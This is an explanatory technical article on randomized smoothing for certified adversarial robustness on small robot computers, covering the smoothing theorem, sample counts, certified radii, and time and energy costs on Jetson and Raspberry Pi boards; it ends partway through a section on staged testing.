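# Certified robustness on small robots: the cost, accuracy and practicality of randomized smoothing and its alternatives

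## Certificates, randomized smoothing and robot computers

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same under every change to its input up to a stated size. Researchers are interested in such proofs because a change to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a neural network return the wrong class. Robots that recognise objects or people through a camera are vulnerable to the same errors, and they act on their networks' output.

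Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to obtain certificates for large networks. It runs an ordinary network on many noisy copies of one image and counts how often the network predicts each class. A theorem then converts the winning class's share into a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can alter the winning class. The standard procedure is too slow for many robots because it runs the network about 100,000 times per image, and a robot often has a few hundredths of a second before the next image arrives.

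### Adversarial perturbations and the defences that failed

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes to make a model fail. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) computed such changes for iCub, a humanoid research robot. iCub crops the object in front of its camera, uses a pretrained deep network to turn the crop into 4,096 features, and feeds them to a simple classifier that the robot can retrain while running. The attack starts from a real image and repeatedly computes and applies the small pixel change that would most raise a chosen class's score over its closest rival's, keeping the total change under a limit. A barely visible change made the classifier label a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup. A second version of the attack altered only the pixels of the bottle's label to simulate a sticker, though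 the team did not print one.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect on the network. Melis and colleagues moved each training image by an ℓ2 distance of 10 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). Their pixel values appear to run from 0 to 255, so a change of 10 spread evenly over the 49,152 values of a crop would alter each value by less than a twentieth of a grey level. A random change of that length shifted the network's features by 0.022 on average, while an adversarial one shifted them by 2.386, about 108 times as far. A robot that works well with a grainy camera may therefore still be easy to attack.

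Modifying a network until known attacks stop working has a poor record as a defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Attacks like those on the iCub need a gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and seven of the nine defences worked by disrupting it. Some inserted a step that has no derivative, others randomised the input, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation where the derivative was missing, averaged over the randomness, and rewrote the long computations in other variables. These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, survived, but with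 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Designers then began to attack their own defences before publishing them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and concluded that nobody can automate a good attack, because each defence needs its own. Evaluations can still overstate robustness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes how this happens with defences that add decoy classes to a network. A standard attack stops once it has pushed an image into a decoy class, because that registers as a success, so the measured robustness is too high.

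Failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists. A certificate rules out every successful perturbation within its size limit, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet, which makes the extra computation worth considering.

### The smoothing theorem

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed model from an ordinary network, called the base model. The smoothed model returns the class that the base model gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of that noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A sample is one run of the base model on one noisy copy of the input. The top-class probability is the chance that a sample yields the smoothed model's class.

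Two earlier groups had proved that smoothed models resist perturbations, with radii smaller than the true ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can support. Let p be a lower bound on the top-class probability, with p above one half. The smoothed model then returns the same class for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

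R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. R is the certified radius. If an upper bound q on the probability of every other class is also available, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to the first formula when q = 1 − p.

The proof bounds how badly the base model could behave. Picture the noisy copies of an image as a round cloud of points centred on that image. The base model assigns the top class to some region of space, and that region contains a fraction p of the cloud. An attacker who perturbs the image by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. Only p is known about the region, so the proof must cover the region that would lose the most of the cloud after the shift.

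That worst region consists of the points where the shifted cloud is least dense relative to the original cloud, added in order until they hold a fraction p of the original cloud (this is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistical testing). For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it is lowest for the points furthest back. The worst region is therefore a half-space, containing everything behind a flat wall at right angles to δ, and the wall is a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) in front of the original image. Until the centre of the moving cloud reaches the wall, more than half of the cloud is behind it and the top class still wins. The centre reaches the wall when the perturbation has length σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

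For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by about 82 of 255 grey levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5 levels each. Neither change would alter the predicted class, nor would any other change within the radius.

The theorem holds for any base model, regardless of its architecture or training. Its radius is exact when a flat boundary separates two classes, but can be far too small for boundaries of other shapes. Cohen and colleagues constructed a case in which no perturbation changes the class, yet the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero. Proving a larger radius requires knowing more about the base model than its class probabilities.

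### Certifying an input and predicting its class

Nobody can calculate the top-class probability of a neural network exactly, so the certification procedure estimates it by sampling. The procedure has a failure probability α, the chance that an unlucky draw produces a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001 per input and proceeded as follows.

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies of the input, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
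2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count how many times the candidate comes out.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound p on the candidate's probability with the Clopper-Pearson method. The bound is the value at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have probability exactly α.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no certificate.

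The second batch must use new samples because the winning class's lead in the first batch may be partly luck, and a bound computed from the same votes could then be too high. Choosing the wrong class from the first batch does little harm, because that class will usually get less than half the votes in the second batch and the procedure will abstain.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all n samples agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table applies the procedure's formulas with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, once for unanimous samples and once for 90% agreement.

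| Samples (n) | Bound p, all agree | Radius | Bound p, 90% agree | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.775 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 0.867 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 0.897 | 0.32 |

Extra samples help mainly on inputs where the base model almost always predicts the same class. At 90% agreement, going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 raises the radius only from 0.28 to 0.32. At full agreement, the radius keeps growing slowly as samples are added. By this formula, a radius of 4σ needs about 220,000 unanimous samples; Cohen and colleagues round this number to 100,000.

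A robot that needs only the class can use a cheaper procedure. Prediction draws one batch of samples, compares the counts of the two most frequent classes, and tests whether the lead could be the result of a fair coin. If the test rules that out at level α, the procedure returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 samples, two classes in play and α = 0.001, a split of 67 to 33 is enough and a split of 66 to 34 is not. The guarantee is that the procedure returns a class other than the smoothed model's with probability at most α. There is no radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, prediction with σ = 0.25 behaved like this in the tests of Cohen and colleagues:

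| Samples per image | Correct class | Wrong class | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

The 100-sample version abstained mostly on images that the smoothed model gets wrong anyway, so it loses only four points of accuracy. It took 0.15 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, while a certificate took 110 seconds. A statement that a robot "runs randomized smoothing" could refer to either procedure, so readers need to know which one it runs.

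An attacker can also exploit abstention. A certificate covers the ideal smoothed model, which has exact probabilities, but in practice the classifier estimates them from a limited number of samples. If a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius leaves the right class barely ahead of its rival, the classifier will abstain most of the time. An attacker could therefore stop a robot that halts whenever its classifier abstains, without ever causing a wrong classification. Cohen and colleagues note that one could prove a variant of the theorem that reserves a margin for this case.

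A certificate also does not establish that the class is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the radius measures the distance to the nearest input with a different class, and that an image that an attacker has already altered can be certified for the wrong class. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.25, the formula gives it a radius of 0.17 on every image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Computing it requires the true labels, which exist for a test set but not for a robot in operation. The robot can rely on a conditional guarantee that if the clean image would have received the right class with radius R, an attacker limited to perturbations shorter than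 R cannot change that class.

### Training on noise and choosing σ

The theorem applies to any base model, but a network trained only on clean images usually gets poor certificates because the noise is so large. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 norm of 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97. At this noise level, a certificate covers only perturbations with a norm below 1. Almost every noisy copy therefore lies far from any image in a clean training set, and the network has not been trained to classify it.

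Cohen and colleagues therefore added fresh Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same σ they later used for certification, and kept the correct labels. Certified accuracy fell when the two noise levels differed, and fell more when the training noise was too weak than when it was too strong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with and without noise training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reports a sharp drop without it. The paper counts the need for this training as a practical defect, because it takes time, can lower accuracy on clean images, and rules out certifying someone else's trained network as it is. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reviews one way to avoid it, which is to put a denoising network in front of the pretrained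 one, but a robot then has to run the denoiser once per sample as well.

The certified radius is proportional to σ, so more noise would give larger certificates if the base model's predictions stayed equally consistent. In practice, they become less consistent as noise obscures the image. The table below shows the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 samples. The column for radius 0 gives the smoothed model's plain accuracy.

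| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros follow from the sampling ceiling, which prevents any image from getting a radius above 0.95 at σ = 0.25. A designer has to choose σ before training, ideally based on the radius the application needs. Using σ = 1.00 instead of σ = 0.25 lowers plain accuracy by 30 points, so it makes sense only if certifying radii of 1 or more matters more than that loss. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where certified accuracy is 49% at radius 0.5 (σ = 0.25) and 12% at radius 3.0 (σ = 1.00).

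The meaning of an ℓ2 radius depends on image resolution. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves independent noise, so a network that works at a given σ on small images can work at 2σ on images with twice the side length, and Cohen and colleagues prove that its radius doubles too. Shrinking a robot's camera images to save time should therefore reduce the ℓ2 radii. It does not reduce protection per pixel, because the same change to every pixel also has half the norm in an image with half the side length.

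Many attacks limit the change to each value separately. Kumari and colleagues explain that the certificate against such an attack is the ℓ2 radius divided by the square root of the number of values. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of up to 2.3 grey levels per value for a CIFAR-10 image and a third of a level for a 224 × 224 image, whereas a common test of defences allows eight. In its review of defences, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) rightly lists as a weakness of smoothing that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations a person could not see.

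Attacks on physical robots often use adversarial patches, which change a few pixels by a large amount. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch made a real robot fail every task the researchers tried, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that printed patches disrupted a real robot's handling of objects. A patch that covers 20 × 20 pixels and moves each colour value by half its range has an ℓ2 norm of about 17, several times the largest radius in the ImageNet results, so an ℓ2 certificate of ordinary size does not protect against it.

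### Three classes of robot computer

Small robots carry roughly three kinds of computer. The figures here are order-of-magnitude estimates for each class because products and power settings differ. A designer needs the data sheet for the exact part.

| Class | Memory | Power | Images per second with a suitably small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | hundreds of kilobytes to a few megabytes | tens to hundreds of milliwatts | a few to some tens |
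| Raspberry Pi-type board | about 1 to 16 gigabytes | a few watts to about 12 | a few to about 30 |
| Jetson-type module | 4 gigabytes to several tens | about 7 watts to several tens | 30 or more |

The smallest drones use microcontrollers. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an attack on PULP-Frontnet, a network for the Crazyflie nano-drone that estimates where a person is standing and which way they face. The drone steers by that estimate, so errors in it cause errors in flight. The theorem above applies to classifiers and would need changes to cover PULP-Frontnet, which outputs coordinates.

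In randomized smoothing, memory limits how many noisy copies of an image the computer can process together. One 224 × 224 colour image in 32-bit numbers takes 0.6 megabytes. Many microcontrollers have less memory than that, so they must work on smaller images, one copy at a time. A Raspberry Pi-type board has room for a batch of 100 copies (60 megabytes), but it usually runs the network on a handful of processor cores, so batching saves little time. A Jetson-type module has a graphics processor that shares the main memory and can process many copies in parallel, though far fewer than a desktop card can. Lin and colleagues, who chose the Raspberry Pi 4 and the Jetson Orin Nano as their test devices, give this lack of parallel capacity as a main reason smoothing is so slow on small computers.

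The frame budget, the time between two sensor readings, is 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. If the samples run one after another, each run of the base model can take at most 0.33 milliseconds for a prediction from 100 samples, or 0.33 microseconds for the standard certificate, which uses 100,000.

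## Calculating the time and energy a certificate takes

Designers first have to decide whether the robot needs a certified radius for every frame, or whether they can certify a test set before deployment and have the robot compute only smoothed predictions. A standard certificate takes about 100,000 samples and a smoothed prediction about 100, so this decision usually affects time and energy more than the choice of computer does.

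### A radius for every frame, or certified accuracy measured beforehand

Suppose a robot's software computes the class "person" and a radius of 0.4 for a frame. The smoothed model then returns "person" for every image within 0.4 of that frame. If an attacker altered the frame by less than 0.4, the model would also have returned "person" for the original image. An attacker therefore cannot have changed the class of any frame whose radius is larger than the biggest alteration the attacker can make, although the class may still be wrong.

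Certified accuracy measured beforehand describes a set of frames as a whole. If a smoothed model has a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and the robot's frames resemble the test images, the model will classify about 49% of the frames correctly whatever an attacker does within that radius. Nothing computed on the robot identifies these frames. On each of them, a 100-sample prediction returns the right class or abstains, except with probability α. An attacker can therefore still force abstentions.

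The measured share needs a small correction, because each certificate on the test set may itself be false with probability α. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a share a of m test images passes, the true certified accuracy on those images is, with probability 1 − ρ, at least

[a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

With a = 0.49, m = 500 and both α and ρ at 0.001, this gives 48.0%, a loss of one point. The choice of test images matters more. An estimate from 500 random images has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and no formula corrects for test images that don't resemble what the robot's camera sees.

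Certifying beforehand is slow, but designers do it once per model. Cohen and colleagues report 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a desktop graphics card, so all 10,000 test images take 42 hours. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 hours on one such card. A sample of 500 ImageNet images takes about 15 hours, which most projects have time for.

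For most small robots, certifying beforehand is the better choice. Computing a radius for every frame is worth the time and energy only if the robot behaves differently when the radius is small, for example by slowing down or looking again. A robot that can stand still could also predict on every frame and certify just one frame before an action it cannot undo.

### The largest radius that n samples allow

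If the top-class probability is p, all n samples return that class with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the bound p = α^(1/n) from the first section, and with it the largest radius that n samples can certify:

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

A certificate requires p above one half, so n must exceed ln(1/α)/ln 2, which is 9.97 at α = 0.001. It therefore takes at least 10 samples, and even if all 10 agree, the certified radius is close to zero. The table gives the limit at α = 0.001 and the radius that remains if one sample disagrees.

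| Samples (n) | Radius, all agree | Radius, one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003σ | none (abstains) |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.36σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 3.11σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.74σ |

Solving the formula for n gives the smallest number of samples that can certify a required radius R:

n = ln α / ln Φ(R/σ), rounded up,

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A radius of 1σ needs 40 unanimous samples, 2σ needs 301 and 3σ needs 5,114. A less strict α helps little, since n grows only with ln(1/α): accepting a failure probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001 saves a third of the samples. The failure probability also applies to each frame separately, so the chance of at least one false certificate grows over a mission.

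When samples are scarce, a higher noise level can reduce the number needed. A radius of 0.5 is 2σ at σ = 0.25 and needs 301 samples, but it is 1σ at σ = 0.50 and needs only 40. In the CIFAR-10 results given earlier, this increase in noise lowers plain accuracy by 11 points. Forty samples are enough only if they all agree, which happens less often with more noise, so many images will not be certified with that number.

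### What a Jetson or a Raspberry Pi can sample in one frame

Lin and colleagues timed the standard procedure with 100,000 samples on a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, as a baseline for a faster method that estimates the result from a single pass. They used CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-110 and the much smaller SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet. The table gives their times for 100,000 samples. Its sample counts are calculated from those times by division, and its radii from the formula for R_max.

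| Board and network | Time for 100,000 samples | Samples in 33 ms | Largest radius | Samples in 1 s | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 36 | 0.94σ | 1,089 | 2.49σ |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 100 | 1.50σ | 3,003 | 2.83σ |
| Pi, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 4 | none | 144 | 1.68σ |
| Pi, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 13 | 0.22σ | 416 | 2.13σ |

At 30 frames a second, a full certificate with ResNet-110 on the Jetson therefore takes about as long as 2,750 frames. Even an A100, a data-centre card, is too slow to compute a full certificate for every frame. Lin and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds per certificate on it with the same network, which allows about 340 samples per frame and a radius of at most 2.05σ.

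The limits in the table are optimistic because they are calculated with every sample going into the bound. The procedure also needs a candidate class, which must not be chosen from the same samples. The fastest way to choose it is to run the base model once on the frame without added noise, which leaves one fewer sample for the bound. The limit then falls from 0.94σ to 0.92σ with ResNet-110 on the Jetson, and from 0.22σ to 0.16σ with ShuffleNet on the Pi. A single sample classified differently from the candidate has a larger effect. It lowers the radius from 0.94σ to 0.74σ when 36 samples go into the bound, and forces an abstention when 13 do.

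Predictions without a radius fit into a frame more easily. SqueezeNet on the Jetson can produce a 100-sample prediction in one frame. ResNet-110 can process 36 samples, and if only two classes receive votes, the leading class must win by at least 29 to 7 to pass the test at α = 0.001. ShuffleNet on the Pi can process 13 samples, which must all agree. The test needs at least 11 samples, even when they are unanimous. SqueezeNet on the Pi takes 76 milliseconds to process that many, which is longer than a frame and would limit the robot to 13 frames a second.

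These calculations assume that the robot uses the whole computer to smooth one 32 × 32 image, which few robots can do. Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *CucumberVision at the Edge*, ran a system that finds and measures greenhouse cucumbers on the same two types of board. Just finding the cucumbers took 46 milliseconds per image on the Jetson with a compiled network, which is longer than the frame budget. A robot that classifies several objects per frame must also divide its samples among them. With three objects, SqueezeNet on the Jetson would have 33 samples for each, which would lower the largest radius from 1.50σ to 0.88σ.

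### Batch size and software

The per-frame figures also assume that a sample takes as long in a small batch as it did in the 100,000-sample runs. Lin and colleagues do not give their batch size, but their times suggest that they used batches on the Jetson. A processor has to start each step of a network on the graphics unit separately, and *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) puts the delay at about 10 microseconds per start on an Orin Nano. With at least one start per layer, the starts for ResNet-110 would take about 1.1 milliseconds per sample if it processed one image at a time, which is longer than the 0.92 milliseconds measured for a whole sample.

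Batching helps because the GPU starts each operation once for the whole batch, and the extra images fill computing units that would otherwise be idle. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) measured this during training. For MobileNet, a small image classifier, a batch of 16 took 1.56 times as long as a single image, so each image took about a tenth of the time. Beyond 16, the GPU was full, and doubling the batch nearly doubled the time. LeNet, a tiny network, used only a quarter of the GPU even at a batch of 128.

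Batching also reduces the time per output for larger models. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, took 310 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin to produce one candidate movement and 677 milliseconds to produce a batch of 20. The gain can be small, though. On the older Jetson Nano, *On the Sustainability of AI Inferences in the Edge* (2025) found that batches of 16 to 32 reduced the time per image by at most 20%.

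If Lin and colleagues used batches of several hundred, a batch of 36 or 100 small images may leave part of the Jetson idle, and the radii in the table would then be too high. The only reliable check is to time a batch of the intended size on the board. The usual utilisation reading is not enough, because it records the share of time in which the graphics unit is doing anything, not how much of the unit is busy. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues, 2025) found that this reading can reach 100% while the units that do the arithmetic are often only 15% to 30% busy.

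The Raspberry Pi figures depend less on batch size. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) found that training speed on a Raspberry Pi 5's processor hardly changed between batches of 1, 4 and 16. It also tested the Hailo-8L, a low-power accelerator chip, which was close to full speed at batches just above 4. For several networks, the Hailo-8L matched or beat an Orin Nano at batches of 1 and 4 while using much less power. These were training measurements too, but a chip that runs near full speed on small batches would suit a robot with a few dozen samples per frame.

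Software can matter as much as batch size. Lin and colleagues ran their networks in PyTorch, a general-purpose framework, and did not report a compiled version. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) compares PyTorch with TensorRT, which compiles a network for a particular NVIDIA device, using a fruit detector on an Orin Nano Super. PyTorch took about 29 milliseconds per image, while TensorRT took 12 milliseconds at the same 32-bit precision and 6.2 at 16-bit. If ResNet-110 sped up by as much, the Jetson could draw roughly 85 to 170 samples per frame, and the largest radius would rise from 0.94σ to between 1.4σ and 1.75σ. This estimate is optimistic, because batching may already have removed some of the overhead that compilation removes.

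A compiled network can also give slightly different outputs. In the cucumber system, 16-bit compilation changed the average length error from 0.58 to 0.64 centimetres, a difference too small to be statistically significant with seven cucumbers. A certificate applies to the network that produced the samples, so designers should certify the compiled version. They can do this on the robot's board. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-110 would take the Jetson about 13 hours, even at the PyTorch speed.

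### Larger images, memory and heat

A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image, and the computation in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion. At that rate, the Jetson could process two samples per frame with SqueezeNet and none with ResNet-110. Networks designed for large images shrink them in their first layers, so the real increase is smaller. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for an ImageNet certificate with ResNet-50, about seven times as long as for a CIFAR-10 certificate with ResNet-110. Applying that ratio to the Jetson gives four or five samples per frame, which is still too few for any certificate.

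Higher resolution allows a higher noise level, as the first section explained, but it also reduces the number of samples, which offsets part of the gain. Suppose a board can draw 400 samples per frame at one resolution, for a largest radius of 2.12σ. Doubling the image's side length doubles the usable σ but leaves about 100 samples, so the largest radius becomes 1.50 × 2σ, or 3.0 times the original σ. The ℓ2 radius has grown by 42%, but because the side length has doubled, protection per pixel has fallen by 29%. Starting from 36 samples, the same change leaves nine, which is too few for a certificate. A robot with few samples should therefore classify small crops whenever they show enough detail.

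Microcontrollers can process fewer samples per frame. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) measured integer-arithmetic networks on hardware suitable for very small satellites. The fastest network took 3.2 milliseconds per image, which allows 10 samples per frame, the minimum for a certificate. The slowest took 30.4 milliseconds, so it could run only once per frame. Energy use rose with image size. SqueezeNet used 0.68 millijoules per image on one satellite-photograph dataset and 4.07 millijoules on the highest-resolution dataset.

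Memory rarely limits the total number of samples, because the procedure stores only a count for each class and can discard each noisy copy after use. It does limit the batch size, which is the number of copies processed at once. A network's intermediate results often take more space than its input. In ResNet-50, the first layer's output takes 3.2 megabytes per image in 32-bit numbers, compared with 0.6 for the image, so a batch of 100 needs 320 megabytes for that layer. On a Jetson, the network shares memory with the main processor, which also needs it for mapping, planning and the camera. Small images avoid the problem, since 100 copies of a CIFAR-10 image take 1.2 megabytes.

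If smoothing uses all the time available for each frame, the computer stays at full load for as long as the robot runs. A hot processor lowers its clock speed, which a benchmark of a few seconds will miss. Kaur and colleagues ran their system on a Raspberry Pi 4 without a fan for 30 minutes, checking temperature, clock speed and the board's warning flags every five seconds, and found no slowdown. This is encouraging for robots with open airflow, but a robot with a sealed case in the sun should be tested separately for at least the length of a mission.

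### Energy per certificate

Energy is power multiplied by time. If the Jetson draws 15 watts for the 91.8 seconds its certificate takes, it uses 1,377 joules, or about 1.4 kilojoules. Lin and colleagues report no energy measurements, so the table below uses assumed power draws of 15 watts for the Jetson, its nominal limit in a common power mode, and 5.5 watts for the Pi, which is within the range of 5.4 to 5.7 watts that Kaur and colleagues measured. The assumed battery capacity is 20 watt-hours (72 kilojoules), a plausible size for a small wheeled robot.

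| Board and network | Energy per certificate | Share of battery |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 1.4 kJ | 1.9% |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 0.5 kJ | 0.7% |
| Pi, SqueezeNet | 3.8 kJ | 5.3% |
| Pi, ShuffleNet | 1.3 kJ | 1.8% |

Computing 52 certificates with ResNet-110 on the Jetson would drain the battery, even if the robot never moved. With SqueezeNet, the Pi draws about a third as much power as the Jetson but takes 21 times as long, so it uses nearly eight times as much energy.

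The actual power draw could be higher or lower than the assumed 15 watts, so a power mode's name is a poor substitute for a measurement. Kaur and colleagues measured 10.1 watts in the 15-watt mode, which would lower the ResNet-110 energy figure to 0.9 kilojoules. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (2026) reports that an Orin Nano drew 19.9 watts in the same nominal mode while running a ResNet classifier, which would raise the figure to 1.8 kilojoules.

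In that work, the ResNet used 0.072 joules per run and MobileViT-XXS, a small transformer network, used 0.036, so 100,000 runs would take 7.2 and 3.6 kilojoules. The fruit detector used about 0.48 joules per image in PyTorch and 0.17 when compiled at 16-bit precision. Even when compiled, it would use 17 kilojoules for 100,000 runs, nearly a quarter of the battery. The estimate for ResNet-110 is only 0.014 joules per sample. Its tiny images and batching plausibly explain much of the difference. In the Eventprop work, larger batches reduced energy per sample by a factor of up to 20 for small models.

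For a robot that samples within each frame, the energy per frame is nearly fixed. A Jetson at 15 watts uses 0.5 joules in 33 milliseconds, whether it computes 36 samples or 100 in that time. The same computer drew about 4 watts when mostly idle in the measurements with MobileViT, so continuous smoothing adds about 11 watts. If the rest of the robot and the idle computer together draw 10 watts, the 20-watt-hour battery lasts two hours without smoothing and 57 minutes with it.

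Switching to a lower power mode can increase both the time and the energy a task takes. Kaur and colleagues found that their Jetson used 73% more energy per cucumber in its 7-watt mode than in its 15-watt mode. Power fell only from 10.1 to 7.2 watts, which implies that the work took about 2.4 times as long, and the board continued to draw its idle power throughout. A robot that needs a fixed number of samples should usually draw them quickly and then let its computer idle.

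Published energy figures are comparable only if they cover the same parts of the board. Kaur and colleagues measured the whole board's input power with the Jetson's built-in sensor, added up the energy over the working period, and recorded the idle level separately in each mode. The Raspberry Pi 4 has no such sensor, so they measured its supply externally. The Eventprop measurements covered only the sum of two of the Jetson's internal supply lines. To find how much smoothing shortens a mission, designers need the whole board's input power, measured with and without smoothing.

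## Using fewer samples while keeping the guarantee

Most of the 100,000 samples in a standard certificate go into finding the largest radius an image supports. Designers often know beforehand which radius the robot needs, and a few dozen or a few hundred samples can be enough to certify that radius.

### Testing one radius

By the formula in the previous section, certifying a radius R takes ln α / ln p₀ samples that all agree on the class, where p₀ = Φ(R/σ) is the lowest top-class probability at which R can be certified.

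If m of the n samples return another class, the test needs the probability of seeing m or fewer disagreements when each sample disagrees with probability 1 − p₀. The certificate is sound when

Σ C(n, j) (1 − p₀)ʲ p₀ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ α, summed over j from 0 to m,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from n. The table gives the smallest n that satisfies this for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Radius | p₀ | All agree | One disagrees | Five disagree |
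|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.691 | 19 | 26 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 40 | 54 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 301 | 402 | 718 |

One disagreement raises the number of samples by about a third, and five raise it to about two and a half times the minimum. The number rises much faster when the target radius is close to the image's true radius. An image on which 90% of samples agree has a true radius of about 0.32. Certifying 0.25 takes about 360 samples, and certifying 0.30 takes about 4,200, because n grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true probability and p₀.

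Each entry in the table assumes that the designer fixed n before drawing any samples. A robot that draws 301 samples, gets one disagreement and continues to 402 is running a different test with a higher failure probability.

### Why repeated checking produces false certificates

Suppose a robot tests for radius 0.25 and computes an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound after every sample, stopping as soon as the bound passes p₀. It can stop after 40 samples with no disagreement, after 54 with one, or after 67 with two. If an image's top-class probability is just below p₀, any certificate for radius 0.25 is false. The chance of issuing one is 0.0010 at the first stopping point, rising to 0.0017 by the second and 0.0021 by the third, which is twice the stated α.

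The chance keeps rising because each new sample could make the bound too high. It reaches a few per cent by 100,000 samples, according to a normal approximation. If the robot never stopped sampling, the bound would be certain to exceed the true probability at some point, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

The same problem arises when a robot draws more samples after an inconclusive result. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the first test has already used up the whole allowed failure probability, leaving none for a second test.

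### Testing in stages

One solution is to plan a few checks in advance and divide α among them. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh samples, each with a failure probability of α/4. A stage certifies the radius if the lower bound on the top-class probability is high enough, gives up if an upper bound shows that success is unlikely, and otherwise passes the image to the next stage. Giving up wrongly loses a certificate but cannot create a false one.

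The tests ran ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 images, using an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. For a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25, the method used about 4,900 samples per image, one-twentieth as many as the standard procedure. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of images that finished at each stage.

| Stage | New samples | Images finished | Share of all samples spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|
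| 1 | 100 | 75.4% | 2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 16.0% | 4% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 5.6% | 13% |
| 4 | 120,000 | 3.0% | 82% |

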